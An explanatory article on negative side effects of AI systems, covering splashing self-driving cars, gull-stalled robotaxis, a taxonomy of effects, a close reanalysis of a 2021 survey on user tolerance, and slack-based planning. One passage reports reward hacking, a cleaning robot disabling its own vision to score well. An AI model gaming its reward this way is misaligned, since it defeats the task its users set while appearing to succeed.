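# Negative side effects of AI systems and how people judge them

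## What counts as a negative side effect

A negative side effect of an AI system is an undesired effect of its actions, in addition to the effect its designers intended. A cleaning robot that splashes the wall while mopping the floor has produced one, and so has a delivery robot that brings coffee but spills some on the carpet. The effect may fall on the user, meaning the person who owns, operates or rides in the system or gives it its task, or on a bystander, who never chose to use it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists negative side effects first among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. How bad an effect is depends partly on what it does and partly on who has to live with it, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from distinguishing these two factors.

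*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that drives through a puddle without slowing down and soaks a pedestrian. Its makers carefully designed and tested it to yield to pedestrians and follow traffic rules. But if its objective is to minimise travel time, driving fast through the puddle is the optimal choice, because the objective doesn't include keeping pedestrians' clothes dry.

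Calling a side effect "undesired" therefore requires saying who doesn't want it. Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, the economics term for costs that one party's actions impose on others. They add that if everybody likes a side effect, nobody needs to prevent it. A splash that delights a child on a hot day is a side effect of the drive but not a negative one.

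### Why side effects arise

An autonomous system plans with a model, an internal description of its surroundings and of what its actions do. Designers include what matters for the task and leave out most of the rest. Amodei and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a robot that has to move a box across a room where a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designers can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but they would also need penalties for damaging the electrical sockets, the walls, and everything else in the room. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to everything else in it, so a tiny gain on the task is enough to justify a major disruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, describes what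 is missing as implicit safety constraints. Someone who asks a robot to move a box also wants it to avoid scratching the furniture or bumping into people, but would not think to mention it.

Optimus Ride (2017), a company testing self-driving vehicles in Boston, reported that even light rain left large puddles that obscured the lane markings. The report treats puddles as a driving problem because they hide markings the car needs. Water splashed on a passer-by's coat does not affect the car's driving in this way.

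A second cause is distributional shift, which means that people use a system in places unlike those where its makers tested it. A design decision that was harmless in testing can matter a great deal after a wide release. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the product reached Asia.

Preferences also vary between people and cultures, and designers find them hard to specify in advance. In *It's No Use Honking. The Robot at the Wheel Can't Hear You*, Beene reported a small example from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. According to the roboticist Missy Cummings, Waymo's cars cut corners more closely than human drivers do, and the company changed the software to make turns more comfortable for passengers. Collision testing would not have revealed this complaint about comfort.

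### Violating a preference and altering the surroundings

A side effect can do harm by violating a particular person's preferences or by altering the surroundings so that something ends up broken, dirty or blocked. Either kind of harm can occur without the other. Some cars with active lane-keeping, a feature that steers the car toward the middle of its lane, swerve left and right several times to determine their position. The swerving leaves no mark on the road, but on a curvy or hilly stretch it can startle or panic the driver. A robot that shorts out a socket behind a cupboard has done damage even if nobody knows about it yet. The puddle case involves both kinds of harm, because the pedestrian's coat gets wet and the pedestrian does not want a wet coat.

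Altering the surroundings looks like the more objective of the two, because an engineer could in principle measure it without asking anybody, but the measurement needs a baseline. Amodei and colleagues consider the obvious options, the simplest of which is to penalise the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state of the world, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀. A robot under that penalty would resist every change, including natural ones and those that people make. It might put back a cup that somebody had just picked up.

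A better baseline is the state the world would have reached if the robot had stood still, because this counts only the changes the robot caused. But standing still can also do harm, for example when the robot is helping someone carry a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designer describes the world, since a spinning fan can be described as a constant feature of the room or as a constant stream of changes. Somebody has to decide which changes matter, and that decision brings preferences back in. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that measures of this kind ignore what people want and so may penalise every side effect, including welcome ones. Such a measure would also miss the swerving car if it covered only the world outside the car.

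### Failure, attack and the wrong goal

Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude system failures and deliberate attacks from their study of negative side effects. A car with a dead battery has failed. If an attacker feeds false signals to a car's sensors to make it crash, the crash is intended, and better security would do more to prevent it than a more complete model of the street.

Failures and side effects are harder to separate than this suggests. Futurism's *Busy Roadways Clogged as Waymo Becomes Stumped by Small Puddle* described a driverless taxi in Austin, Texas, that stopped short of a small puddle under an overpass and took up an entire lane while other traffic converged around it. This car was too cautious about water, whereas the splashing car showed no caution at all. It failed as a taxi, but the blocked lane was a side effect for the drivers behind it, who had no stake in its trip.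 Here it works better to sort the effects by who bears them than to sort whole events into failures and side effects.

Researchers disagree about whether side effects always come from a wrongly chosen goal. Amodei and colleagues attribute both side effects and reward hacking to a designer writing down the wrong objective. In reward hacking, a system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. Their example is a cleaning robot that earns reward when it finds no mess and so disables its own vision. That robot leaves the floor dirty, whereas a robot with a side effect cleans the floor but breaks a vase. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue, using evidence involving seagulls, that a system can produce side effects even when it pursues a legitimate goal, one that matches what its user wants.

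nuTonomy, a Massachusetts start-up, tested self-driving cars in Singapore and then in Boston, where gulls sit in the road. Jalopnik's *Fahckin' Seagulls Menace Boston's Self-Driving Cars* relayed an explanation that the company's chief executive, Karl Iagnemma, had given the *Boston Globe*. The car treats one bird as small enough to ignore, but a flock looks like a single big object. The Singapore tests had involved no gulls. In a report to the city, nuTonomy (2017) wrote that its cars had met the birds repeatedly and that "we now identify them correctly". Correct identification seems not to have been enough. BloombergQuint's *Self-Driving Cars Can Handle Neither Rain nor Sleet nor Snow* described gulls that stopped the cars just by standing in the street, unbothered by the quiet electric motors, until engineers programmed the cars to creep forward and startle them.

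Accounts differ on how serious this was. According to Jalopnik, the car slowed down until the birds flew off and then carried on, much as a human driver would. According to a public repository of real cases, which Saisubramanian's group maintains at Oregon State University, the car could not finish its task until a driver took over. The repository dates the incident to September 2018, well after nuTonomy had reported gulls to the city, so the entry is probably based on the press coverage. Either way, the car avoided running into things, as passengers want, but it lacked the information that gulls move when a car edges toward them.

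The gulls may not fully refute the 2016 account. Amodei and colleagues have a separate category, distributional shift, for systems with the right objective and the wrong beliefs, and they would presumably put the gulls there. Part of the disagreement is therefore about classification, but it still matters in practice, because an engineer who assumed every side effect came from a bad goal would have gone back to "do not hit obstacles" and found nothing to fix.

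Obeying traffic law is another reasonable goal with unwanted results. Beene found that since the beginning of 2016, other vehicles in California had rear-ended self-driving cars in autonomous mode 13 times, out of 31 collisions involving such cars. Analysts attributed this to a mismatch with human drivers, who do not expect the car ahead to stop completely at every stop sign. This is the analysts' interpretation, as the state's crash reports do not assign blame.

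### Seven properties

Saisubramanian and colleagues sort side effects by seven properties. Most of the examples below are theirs.

| Property | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad is the effect, from mild to safety-critical? | Splashing a pedestrian lies in the middle; failing to detect a construction worker's hand gestures lies at the top. |
| Reversibility | Can the system, or anyone else, undo it? | Fresh paint covers marks on a wall; a broken vase stays broken. |
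| Avoidability | Can the system complete the task without it? | If every road to the destination has puddles, no dry route exists. |
| Frequency | Is it common or rare? | A robot that dirties rugs does so constantly in a home full of them. |
| Stochasticity | Does it always follow from the same conditions? | A robot that slips while pushing a box might scratch the wall in only 20 percent of slips. |
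| Observability | Can the system detect the effect, or the conditions that trigger it? | A robot's sensors may register a scratch fully, partly or not at all. |
| Exclusivity | Does it prevent the system from completing the task? | The gulls held up the car; the splash does not. |

Reversibility depends on who is available to help. The robot that marked the wall may be unable to repaint it, but a person can, so the effect counts as reversible. Avoidability depends on the task. artint.info's *Social Impact*, part of a textbook on AI, notes that a delivery robot should not run over cats but may be unable to avoid ants if it works outdoors. When an effect is unavoidable, somebody has to weigh it against the task, and the decision depends on tolerance, meaning how much of the effect a particular person will put up with.

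The average frequency of an effect can be misleading, because an effect that is rare across all the homes or streets where people use a system may still occur daily in a few of them. A manufacturer and an unlucky customer could then accurately describe the same effect as rare and constant, respectively.

In the taxonomy, observability covers only whether the system, rather than the person, can detect a side effect. A robot may detect the scratch it made on a wall but make another because it has no information that scratches are unwelcome. A Waymo taxi similarly detected a problem but responded wrongly on a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, in April 2026. According to Vezess' *Több ezer önvezető autót hívnak vissza* (2026), the empty taxi detected the floodwater and slowed down, but still drove into it and was swept away. Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles as a result.

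Exclusivity matters mostly because it affects how easily designers discover a side effect. They quickly notice an effect that stops the task, because the robot does not finish, but an effect that lets the task go through as planned doesn't show up in the system's own record of success and can go unnoticed in testing. Most research on prevention deals with effects of this second kind. The gulls are therefore an odd choice for a leading example, since according to the repository they blocked the task completely. One could fairly call the episode a task failure that also made a few drivers honk.

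### Unanticipated by whom

Descriptions of side effects tend to include a word like "unexpected" or "unintended". *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines them as "undesired, unmodeled effects" of a system's actions. A description that uses such words needs to specify whose knowledge or wishes it refers to. The designers may know about an effect that the system does not represent, while the user does not, and the user may know about an effect that a pedestrian does not.

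In its *Quarterly AV Testing Report Q1 2018* (2018), nuTonomy stated that it had experienced no "unanticipated failures" in autonomous mode, and that safety drivers took over in certain traffic scenarios because of known limitations in the software. Both statements can be true because the company was describing what its own engineers expected, while a cyclist riding alongside would not have known about those limitations.

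"Unmodeled" at least makes clear whose perspective counts, since it refers to the system's own model. Taken literally, however, it oddly excludes harm that the model accounts for but the system can't avoid. Suppose engineers add a penalty for splashing to the car's model, but every road to the destination has puddles. The car still drives through one and splashes a pedestrian. The splash is now in the model, so it no longer counts as a negative side effect under the 2022 wording. Yet the 2021 article uses puddles on every road as its example of an unavoidable side effect.

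The formal definition in the 2022 paper avoids this problem because it doesn't refer to anyone's expectations. A function *N*(ζ, *E*) gives the probability that a side effect occurs when the system follows trajectory ζ in environment *E*. A trajectory is the sequence of states the system passes through and the actions it takes in them. The system may or may not have access to *N*. A separate penalty, which depends on the user's tolerance, represents how much anyone minds the side effect.

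It seems best, then, to define negative side effects without regard to whether anyone anticipated them. Anticipation is still an important fact about each case. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that users may accept a system as it is once they learn about a side effect and recognise that it is unavoidable. Users can do that because they decide whether to keep the system, whereas a bystander may learn of the effect only when it affects them.

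### Two senses of safety-critical

People use "safety-critical", the label for the top of the severity scale, in two ways. It ordinarily describes effects that can injure or kill. Saisubramanian and colleagues instead describe the top of the scale by the response it requires, as "safety-critical failures that require suspension of the system deployment". They place the splashing car in the middle of the scale, where the impact is significant but does not require withdrawing the service, and conjecture that many side effects belong there.

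Using this scale to study what people will accept can make claims circular. If "safety-critical" means "bad enough to suspend the system", and operators suspend systems when people will no longer put up with them, then the claim that people tolerate side effects that are not safety-critical is true by definition, and no survey could refute it. The bottom of the scale has the same defect because it also defines severity by what people tolerate. The 2021 article describes mild effects as those "that can be largely ignored", and the 2022 paper has severity begin at "tolerable".

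One can defend the definition by reading "require" strictly, so that an effect requires suspension when a careful operator ought to suspend the system, whether or not anyone does. That reading avoids the circularity, but it needs an independent standard for when suspension is right. The obvious candidate is the risk of injury, which leads back to the ordinary sense.

Events in 2026 show how the two senses can differ. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that the company temporarily stopped service after several of its cars couldn't get through flooded streets in a storm and caused traffic jams. Judged by the remedy, this was safety-critical, though the cars had reportedly only obstructed traffic. A company may also pause service in a flood because it worries about what could happen next. In Atlanta that May, a Waymo taxi drove into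 floodwater and stopped with a woman inside. In WSB-TV's *Here's why a Waymo stopped driving when it hit floodwaters* (2026), Glen Chou of Georgia Tech, a regular Waymo passenger, called such troubles small problems that the company was working on. Waymo had nonetheless taken its cars off the city's streets.

Operators also sometimes keep a system running despite side effects that can injure people. Companies went on testing self-driving cars in California after a series of rear-end collisions, nearly all at low speed and without injuries. Whether an operator suspends a service depends on the danger, but also on publicity, regulators, and how much it costs to stop for a day. A pause in one city during a storm costs a taxi company little. Recalling a million vacuum cleaners would cost far more, and for that reason alone their maker might leave a worse side effect in place.

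To find out whether people tolerate any side effect that is not dangerous, a researcher has to define severity before asking them what they would accept. The definition could, for example, use the chance of injury, the cost of repair or the number of people delayed.

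## A survey on splashing robots and jolting cars

*Understanding User Attitudes Towards Negative Side Effects of AI Systems*, a 2021 paper by Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein, reports a survey of how much of a machine's side effects people would tolerate. It covers a household robot that sprays water on the wall and a self-driving car that jolts its passengers. The researchers describe it as the first study of how users perceive negative side effects. They presented it at CHI, a large academic conference on how people use computers. The publication list of Saisubramanian's laboratory at Oregon State University places the paper in the Late-Breaking Work track, which takes short reports of recent results.

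The percentages come from a companion preprint, *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021), which proposes that users change a machine's surroundings, rather than the machine, to prevent a side effect. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein ran the survey to check two assumptions behind this method, that users are willing to make such changes and that they want fewer side effects even when nobody is in danger. Saisubramanian's slides, *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, explain some of the answer options and give a few results in general terms.

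The preprint analyses 180 valid responses about the robot and 180 about the car, while the slides and the published paper report 183 for each. The difference hardly matters, because adding three responses to the original 180 would change any percentage by less than two points.

### Who answered and what they imagined

The researchers recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They first filled in a questionnaire about their familiarity with AI systems and their fluency in English. Based on the answers, the researchers invited 300 of them, all over 30, to take the main survey. The researchers set a minimum age because earlier research had found older workers on the site less likely to game the system.

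They then discarded incomplete responses and any that took less than a minute, which left about 60 percent of the people they had invited. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein do not say how many of the other 120 never replied, how many gave up and how many answered too fast, so it is hard to judge how many careless responses the filter removed. One minute is a lenient minimum for a survey that asks about tolerance, trust, and willingness to help and to pay.

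Respondents considered three side effects. A household robot sprays water on the wall while it cleans the floor. A self-driving car drives fast through potholes, which jolts its passengers. The same car brakes hard at stop signs, which jerks them. The survey therefore covers both altered surroundings and violated preferences, but the harm always falls on the user, and no respondent answered from the position of a bystander, such as a pedestrian who gets splashed.

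### How much people would tolerate

Most respondents said they would tolerate each effect, although hard braking only just won a majority.

| Side effect | Would tolerate it | Number of people (of 180) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water sprayed on the wall | 76.66% | 138 | 70–83% |
| Bumpy ride over potholes | 87.77% | 158 | 83–93% |
| Hard braking at stop signs | 57.22% | 103 | 50–64% |

The percentages come from the preprint, and the other two columns are calculated from them. The margins of error are for a random sample of 180 people. Mechanical Turk workers are not a random sample of any wider public, so the real uncertainty is larger.

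The gap between acceptance of the bumps and acceptance of the braking is the most solid result in the survey. The same people answered both questions, and 158 accepted the bumps while 103 accepted the braking, so at least 55 people, nearly a third of the sample, accepted the bumps but refused the braking. Careless clicking would not produce this gap, because someone who clicks at random is equally likely to accept either effect.

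Respondents also rated their tolerance from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest. The mean was 3.06 for the robot (95 percent confidence interval ±0.197) and 3.17 for the car (±0.166). The two intervals overlap heavily, so the scores are weak evidence that people are more tolerant of cars than of household robots. For the robot, 66.11 percent of respondents gave a score of 3 or more, and for the car 75 percent did.

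A mean near 3 could come from 180 lukewarm people or from 180 people who disagree, and the width of the confidence interval helps distinguish the two. For the splash, an interval of ±0.197 with 180 responses implies a standard deviation (a measure of how far the scores spread around their mean) of about 1.35. An even split among the five scores would have given 1.41, so opinions seem to have covered nearly the whole scale. The car's scores were somewhat closer together, with a standard deviation of about 1.14.

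If people clicked at random, their scores would average 3 with a standard deviation of 1.41, and 60 percent of them would give a score of 3 or more. The robot's scores are close to that, so some of the apparent disagreement about the splash may be noise. Random clicking can't explain the survey as a whole, though, given the gap between bumps and braking.

The car's score has a different problem. Respondents reacted very differently to the bumps and the braking, but there is only one score for the car, a mean of 3.17, which could reflect either effect or some blend of the two.

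People who said they were willing to tolerate a side effect were not necessarily content with it. Of the 138 people who said they would tolerate the splash, at least 19 rated their tolerance at 1 or 2, since only 119 people gave a score of 3 or more. According to Saisubramanian, respondents chose among low, medium and high tolerance. The headline percentages presumably combine the medium and high answers, which would group people who grudgingly accept a side effect with people who don't mind it.

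### Severity and danger

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein conclude that tolerance varies between individuals and depends on how severe the side effect is. They describe the bumps as mild and the hard braking as relatively severe, but they don't report asking respondents how bad they found each effect. Inferring severity from the answers on tolerance would make the conclusion circular.

The two effects also differ in ways other than severity. A car meets stop signs on most urban trips, while how often it hits potholes depends on the road. A passenger can blame the city for a pothole, but a car that slams on its brakes at a sign it could have detected well in advance is driving badly. Most people have ridden over potholes with a human driver and thought little of it. Any of these differences might explain part of the gap of 30 percentage points between the two answers. The survey still supports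 the finding that people distinguish between side effects. Severity is a plausible reason, but the survey does not isolate it as the cause.

A fairer test would change one thing at a time. The simulations in the researchers' preprint already distinguish shallow potholes, which only shake the passengers, from deep ones, which may also damage the car. The researchers could have described both kinds to respondents and compared the answers.

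The survey's best-known conclusion is that users are generally willing to tolerate side effects that are not safety-critical. This accurately describes what most respondents said, but the reported data can't show that tolerance drops when a side effect becomes dangerous. That would require a comparison with a safety-critical scenario, such as a car that fails to detect a construction worker's hand gestures, and neither the preprint nor the slides report one. Respondents might also have tolerated a small risk of injury, as people do whenever they get into an ordinary car.

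The conclusion also obscures a large minority. Of the 180 respondents, 77 (43%) would not tolerate hard braking, even though the researchers had classed it as not safety-critical. A manufacturer would be wrong to assume that all customers will put up with anything harmless.

Hard braking may not be harmless, because other drivers may run into a car that stops unexpectedly, as analysts thought had happened in California. Some respondents may have thought only of spilled coffee, while others thought of being hit from behind. If so, the 57 percent mixes tolerance for discomfort with tolerance for risk. One could separate the two by stating in the question that the road behind the car is empty.

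The survey also supports conclusions only about users, because it leaves out bystanders. Saisubramanian opens the slides with cars that splash pedestrians, but in the survey a robot splashes the user's own wall. Someone who owns both the robot and the wall can weigh a clean floor against a wet patch, whereas a splashed pedestrian gets no benefit from the car's ride. Users might well tolerate splashing a pedestrian more readily than splashing their own wall, since someone else bears the harm, and pedestrians might hardly tolerate it at all.

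### Trust

About half of the respondents said the side effects would not affect their trust in the system's abilities (52.22 percent for the robot and 50.55 percent for the car). Another 34.44 percent for the robot and 42.78 percent for the car said their trust might suffer if the side effects were not reduced over time.

That leaves 13 percent for the robot and 7 percent for the car, or about 24 and 12 people. They presumably chose the third option described in the slides, "low trust", meant for respondents who do not trust the system to be capable. Twice as many people distrusted the robot, even though a splashed wall is much less alarming than a car that brakes hard. Perhaps they thought that a cleaning robot that makes a mess is failing at its one job, whereas a bumpy car still gets them to work. With numbers this small, though, the difference could easily be partly due to chance.

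The most useful group for a designer to know about is the people whose trust depends on the machine improving. They would give it time, but the answers do not show how long. "Over time" could mean a week or a year of wet walls, and a software team would plan very differently for each.

The options are a little awkward because, as the slides define them, low trust describes how much a person trusts the system, while high trust means that the side effect doesn't change that person's trust. Someone who has no trust in self-driving cars could truthfully answer that a few bumps don't affect their trust, and would then be counted among the most trusting respondents. How often this happened depends on the wording that respondents saw, but asking about trust before and after the side effect would have avoided the problem.

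It is also unclear which side effect the car's trust figures describe. The preprint gives one set of trust results for driving, but the trust chart in the slides is labelled for the bumpy ride. If the published percentages refer to the bumps, the survey provides no trust results for hard braking, the side effect that respondents minded most.

Every answer about trust is a prediction, because respondents imagined a misbehaving machine and estimated how they would feel. The researchers did not give anyone such a machine and measure their trust a month later. People might get used to a jolting car within days, or they might say their trust is unaffected and eventually sell it because of the jolts. Saisubramanian cites 2015 research by Dietvorst and colleagues to warn that users may stop trusting a system and abandon it even when it outperforms humans. If that is right, the half of the sample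 who expected no loss of trust may have overestimated their tolerance.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein nonetheless conclude that reducing side effects is important for improving trust. The survey did not include any system that improved, so it could not measure whether improvement helps. It does support the weaker claim that a large minority of people say their trust depends on improvement. To test the stronger claim, a researcher could lend splashing robots to a hundred households, fix half of the robots with a software update after a month, and then count how many households in each half still used theirs.

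### Help and money

The researchers also wanted to know whether users would help prevent side effects. The slides list several ways to help, including giving the system feedback, marking regions where it can operate safely, and rearranging the surroundings. Saisubramanian reports that users were willing to help and describes feedback as the simplest way to interact with the system.

A person's willingness to give feedback doesn't show how much they will give. In the simulations that accompany the survey, a learning robot receives a budget of 500 pieces of feedback. Saisubramanian and colleagues themselves warn in their 2021 overview that collecting feedback is demanding, especially when it requires constant oversight or overloads the user. A respondent who imagined tapping a thumbs-down button twice a week could reasonably have said yes, but could also reasonably stop well before giving feedback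 500 times.

Respondents were also generally willing to accept slower service, such as a longer route that avoids the potholes. The researchers call this permitted loss of performance "slack". Respondents were more positive about it for the car than for the robot, which Saisubramanian attributes to familiarity, because human drivers also take detours to avoid rough roads. One might have expected the opposite, since a passenger has to sit through the detour, while a robot can spend an extra half hour on the floor when nobody is home. Respondents may have cared more about their own comfort than about water splashed on a wall.

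In either case the answer surely depends on the size of the delay. Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) suggest that if a robot took ten times longer to push a box around a rug instead of across it, its owner might prefer some dirt on the rug. The slides mention only a bounded loss of performance, so the result shows that people will tolerate some delay, but not how much.

The preprint is more precise about physical changes. For the robot, 74.45 percent of respondents were willing to cover the surface with a protective sheet. For the car, 92.5 percent were willing to install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed.

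These answers clarify what respondents meant by tolerating an effect. Of the 180 people who answered about the car, 158 would tolerate the bumps and about 166 would install the sensor. At least about 144 people, or 80 percent, must therefore have given both answers, meaning they could live with the bumps but would still rather be rid of them. For the robot, the corresponding minimum is about half of the sample. This supports the paper's claim well that users tolerate minor side effects but prefer to reduce them, and the support does not depend on what "severe" means.

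Fewer people would spend money. Among those willing to fit the sheet, 64.39 percent would buy it for $10 if the manufacturer did not supply it. Among those willing to install the sensor, 62.04 percent would buy it for $50. These percentages leave out everyone who had already declined the sheet or the sensor. To find the share of all respondents who would pay, one has to multiply:

- Sheet: 0.7445 × 0.6439 ≈ 0.48
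- Sensor: 0.925 × 0.6204 ≈ 0.57

So about 48 percent of all respondents would pay for the sheet and about 57 percent for the sensor. The preprint is slightly ambiguous about whether the 62.04 percent refers to everyone or only to those who wanted the sensor. Arithmetic supports the second reading, since 103 out of 166 people gives 62.04 percent and no whole number out of 180 does. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, because 92.5 percent of 180 people is 166.5, but the discrepancy is too small to change the rounded results.

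| | $10 sheet for the robot | $50 sensor for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Would buy it | 48% | 57% |
| Would fit it only if someone else supplied it | 27% | 35% |
| Would not fit it | 26% | 8% |

(The first column adds up to 101 because of rounding.) With the margins of error for a random sample, the share who would buy the sheet is between 41 and 55 percent, so it is unclear whether buyers are a majority. For the sensor, the range is roughly 50 to 65 percent.

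The people in the middle row want the problem solved but do not think they should pay for it, which is a reasonable view of a robot that sprays the wall. For the car, they make up more than a third of the sample. A company that looked only at the 92.5 percent figure and offered a $50 sensor for sale would lose them.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein conclude that many users will pay as long as the change is affordable relative to the cost of the system. "Many" is fair, but the part about affordability goes beyond the data, because respondents saw only one price for each item. The $50 sensor is also a much smaller fraction of the price of a car than the $10 sheet is of the price of a robot vacuum. If relative cost drove the decision, one would expect willing respondents to buy the sensor noticeably more often than the sheet, but the two shares are almost equal. Respondents also didn't have to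 pay anything when they said yes, and presumably few of them owned a self-driving car to put the sensor in.

The sensor is also weak evidence that people are willing to change the surroundings, because it slows the car down and leaves the potholes in place. In the preprint's driving simulations, by contrast, road authorities fill the potholes or lower the speed limit, which an individual passenger can't do. The sensor might also appeal to people who worry more about their suspension than their comfort. The evidence for willingness to change the surroundings therefore comes mainly from the protective sheet, which three-quarters of respondents would fit and about half would buy.

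### Who is missing, and what came later

The participants were fluent English speakers over 30 who did paid tasks online. The researchers also screened them for familiarity with AI, but the preprint does not specify how much familiarity they required. If they favoured people who already knew and liked such systems, the tolerance figures would be too high for the general public. The age limit may well produce more careful answers, but it excludes people in their twenties, who also buy the kinds of household machines studied.

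Language and culture also affect what a survey finds. A survey only of people who sleep in raised beds would probably have missed the risk of a robot vacuum catching a sleeper's hair. The preprint gives no breakdown by country, income or robot ownership, so readers can't check whether tolerance differed between these groups. The exact percentages should not be applied to other populations. The ranking of bumps above braking seems more likely to hold elsewhere, though that is a guess.

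Later work has sometimes overstated the survey's findings. In their 2022 paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues cite it for the statement that studies with human subjects "have shown" users to be generally willing to make minor changes to their environment. The survey showed only that people say they are willing. They may feel differently when they have to tape a sheet to the skirting board for the third evening.

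Repeating the survey would be more useful now than in 2021, when few people could have ridden in a driverless car. Driverless taxis now have regular passengers, who could answer from experience. The researchers could also show some respondents a video of the robot splashing the wall and others a video of the same robot cleaning without a splash. Comparing the two groups would measure how the splash affects people's opinion of the robot more directly than asking them to imagine it. The publication list at Oregon State University, which runs to 2025, contains no second survey of this kind. Judging by their titles, the laboratory's later papers on side effects deal mostly with planning, learning from feedback, and assigning blame among several robots.

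Those methods need a figure for how much a user will tolerate, and the survey suggests that the average is a poor choice. A third of the respondents rated their tolerance for the household robot at 1 or 2, so a robot set to the mean of 3.06 would splash too much for that third.

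## How a person's tolerance can be built into a robot's plan

A robot's planning program can account for its owner's tolerance only if someone expresses that tolerance as a number. In the standard test problem, a simulated robot must push a box across a room as quickly as possible. A rug lies on the shortest route, and pushing the box over the rug dirties it. The robot's model includes the box, the room and the time each move takes, but not dirt.

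*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020) introduced a way to add the missing information without redesigning the whole model. A redesign could damage the part that already works, and the maker would probably have to take the robot out of service for retesting. Saisubramanian and colleagues developed the method further in their 2022 paper, where they apply it to side effects that are not safety-critical, always follow from the same action in the same place, and do not prevent the robot from finishing its task.

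### Giving side effects a penalty

The formal account separates what happens from how much somebody minds it. What happens is covered by *N*(*ζ*, *E*), the probability introduced earlier that a side effect occurs on path *ζ* (zeta) in environment *E*. Here *E* is a room with the rug in a particular place, and each state on the path records where the robot is and whether it is pushing the box. Two more symbols cover how much somebody minds:

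- *θ* (theta) is a user's tolerance, which takes one of a fixed set of values.
- *R*(*ζ*, *E*), with *N* and *θ* as subscripts in the paper, is the penalty for that path in that environment for a user with tolerance *θ*.

*N* is 1 for any path that pushes the box across the rug and 0 for every other path. *N* is the same for two housemates, because the rug gets equally dirty whoever is watching, but their penalties can differ.

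The paper gives no formula for how *θ* changes the penalty, and the planning algorithm does not use *θ* directly. In the simulations, the penalty is 10 for a severe side effect and 5 for a mild one, whoever the user is. A person's tolerance has to affect the plan in other ways, mainly through the feedback the robot learns from and through slack.

### Planning with slack

The method ranks the task above the side effects. A strict ranking would let the robot protect the rug only when two routes were equally fast. Slack, written *δ* (delta), relaxes this by allowing a fixed loss of task performance. The planner works in three steps:

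1. Find the best expected performance on the task, ignoring side effects.
2. Keep every plan whose performance is at most *δ* worse than that.
3. Choose the plan with the lowest penalty among those. If several tie, choose the one that does the task best.

Suppose the fastest route takes 10 minutes and crosses the rug, and the owner allows a slack of 5 minutes. The robot can then take any route of up to 15 minutes. If the shortest route that avoids the rug takes 14 minutes, the robot takes it. If furniture blocks that route and the shortest one that avoids the rug now takes 18 minutes, the robot takes whichever route of 15 minutes or less does the least harm. That might be a path across one corner of the rug or, if there isn't one, the original 10-minute route.

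The planner can also calculate how much slack it needs to keep the rug clean. It removes every action that causes the side effect, finds the best remaining plan, and subtracts the time the original best plan takes from the time this one takes. The result is 4 minutes in the first case and 8 in the second. If the whole floor is rug, no plan keeps it clean, so the required slack is infinite. The owner can set a lower slack than the calculated one. People in the survey on splashing robots said they would accept some delay, but the planner needs a specific number of minutes.

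Another way to combine the two aims is to add them up. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, give the task and the side effects equal weight. Counting each minute as one unit of cost, and assuming no route cuts the corner of the rug, the two methods choose as follows:

| Clean route takes | Slack of 5 minutes | Equal weights, mild dirt (penalty 5) | Equal weights, severe dirt (penalty 10) |
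|---|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes | Clean route | Clean route (14 against 15) | Clean route (14 against 20) |
| 18 minutes | Over the rug | Over the rug (18 against 15) | Clean route (18 against 20) |

The methods differ in the last cell. Under equal weights, a worse stain justifies a longer detour, whereas slack caps the detour however bad the stain is. Slack can also make the robot too cautious, because it will use all 5 minutes to avoid a speck of dust. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that many users would dislike this. But people can understand slack. An owner can say "no more than five minutes late" but would struggle to say how many minutes a stain is worth.

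Slack also changes what the penalties mean. The third step only compares penalties with one another, so doubling all of them does not change the chosen plan. Someone who minds every side effect twice as much as a housemate will get the same plan unless they allow more slack. The penalties therefore show which effects a person minds more than others. Slack is the delay the person will accept to avoid those effects, so someone who tolerates dirt easily needs little of it.

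The formal version applies the limit to each action separately, which makes it stricter than the three steps suggest. An action stays available only if it loses no more than (1 − *γ*)*δ* compared with the best action in that state, where *δ* (delta) is the slack and *γ* (gamma) is a discount factor, a number below 1 that gives later outcomes less weight. With the researchers' value of 0.95 for *γ* and a slack of 5 minutes, no single action may lose more than a quarter of a minute. These losses cannot add up to more than the slack, but a planner that applied the rule literally could reject the 14-minute route if its extra 4 minutes came from one or two turns.

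Recent papers rank or combine the two aims differently. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies the rate of harm by a factor *β*, which it interprets as aversion to risk, and subtracts the result from the outcome. A more cautious user gets a larger *β*, with no fixed limit on how much performance the system gives up. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reverses the order of the slack method. The effect on the person affected has to be acceptable first, and the system pursues its own objective within that limit. A robot built this way would take the 18-minute route, and a 40-minute one if necessary. That seems excessive for a rug but sensible for anything that could injure someone, and Saisubramanian and colleagues themselves expect safety-critical effects to require a different order.

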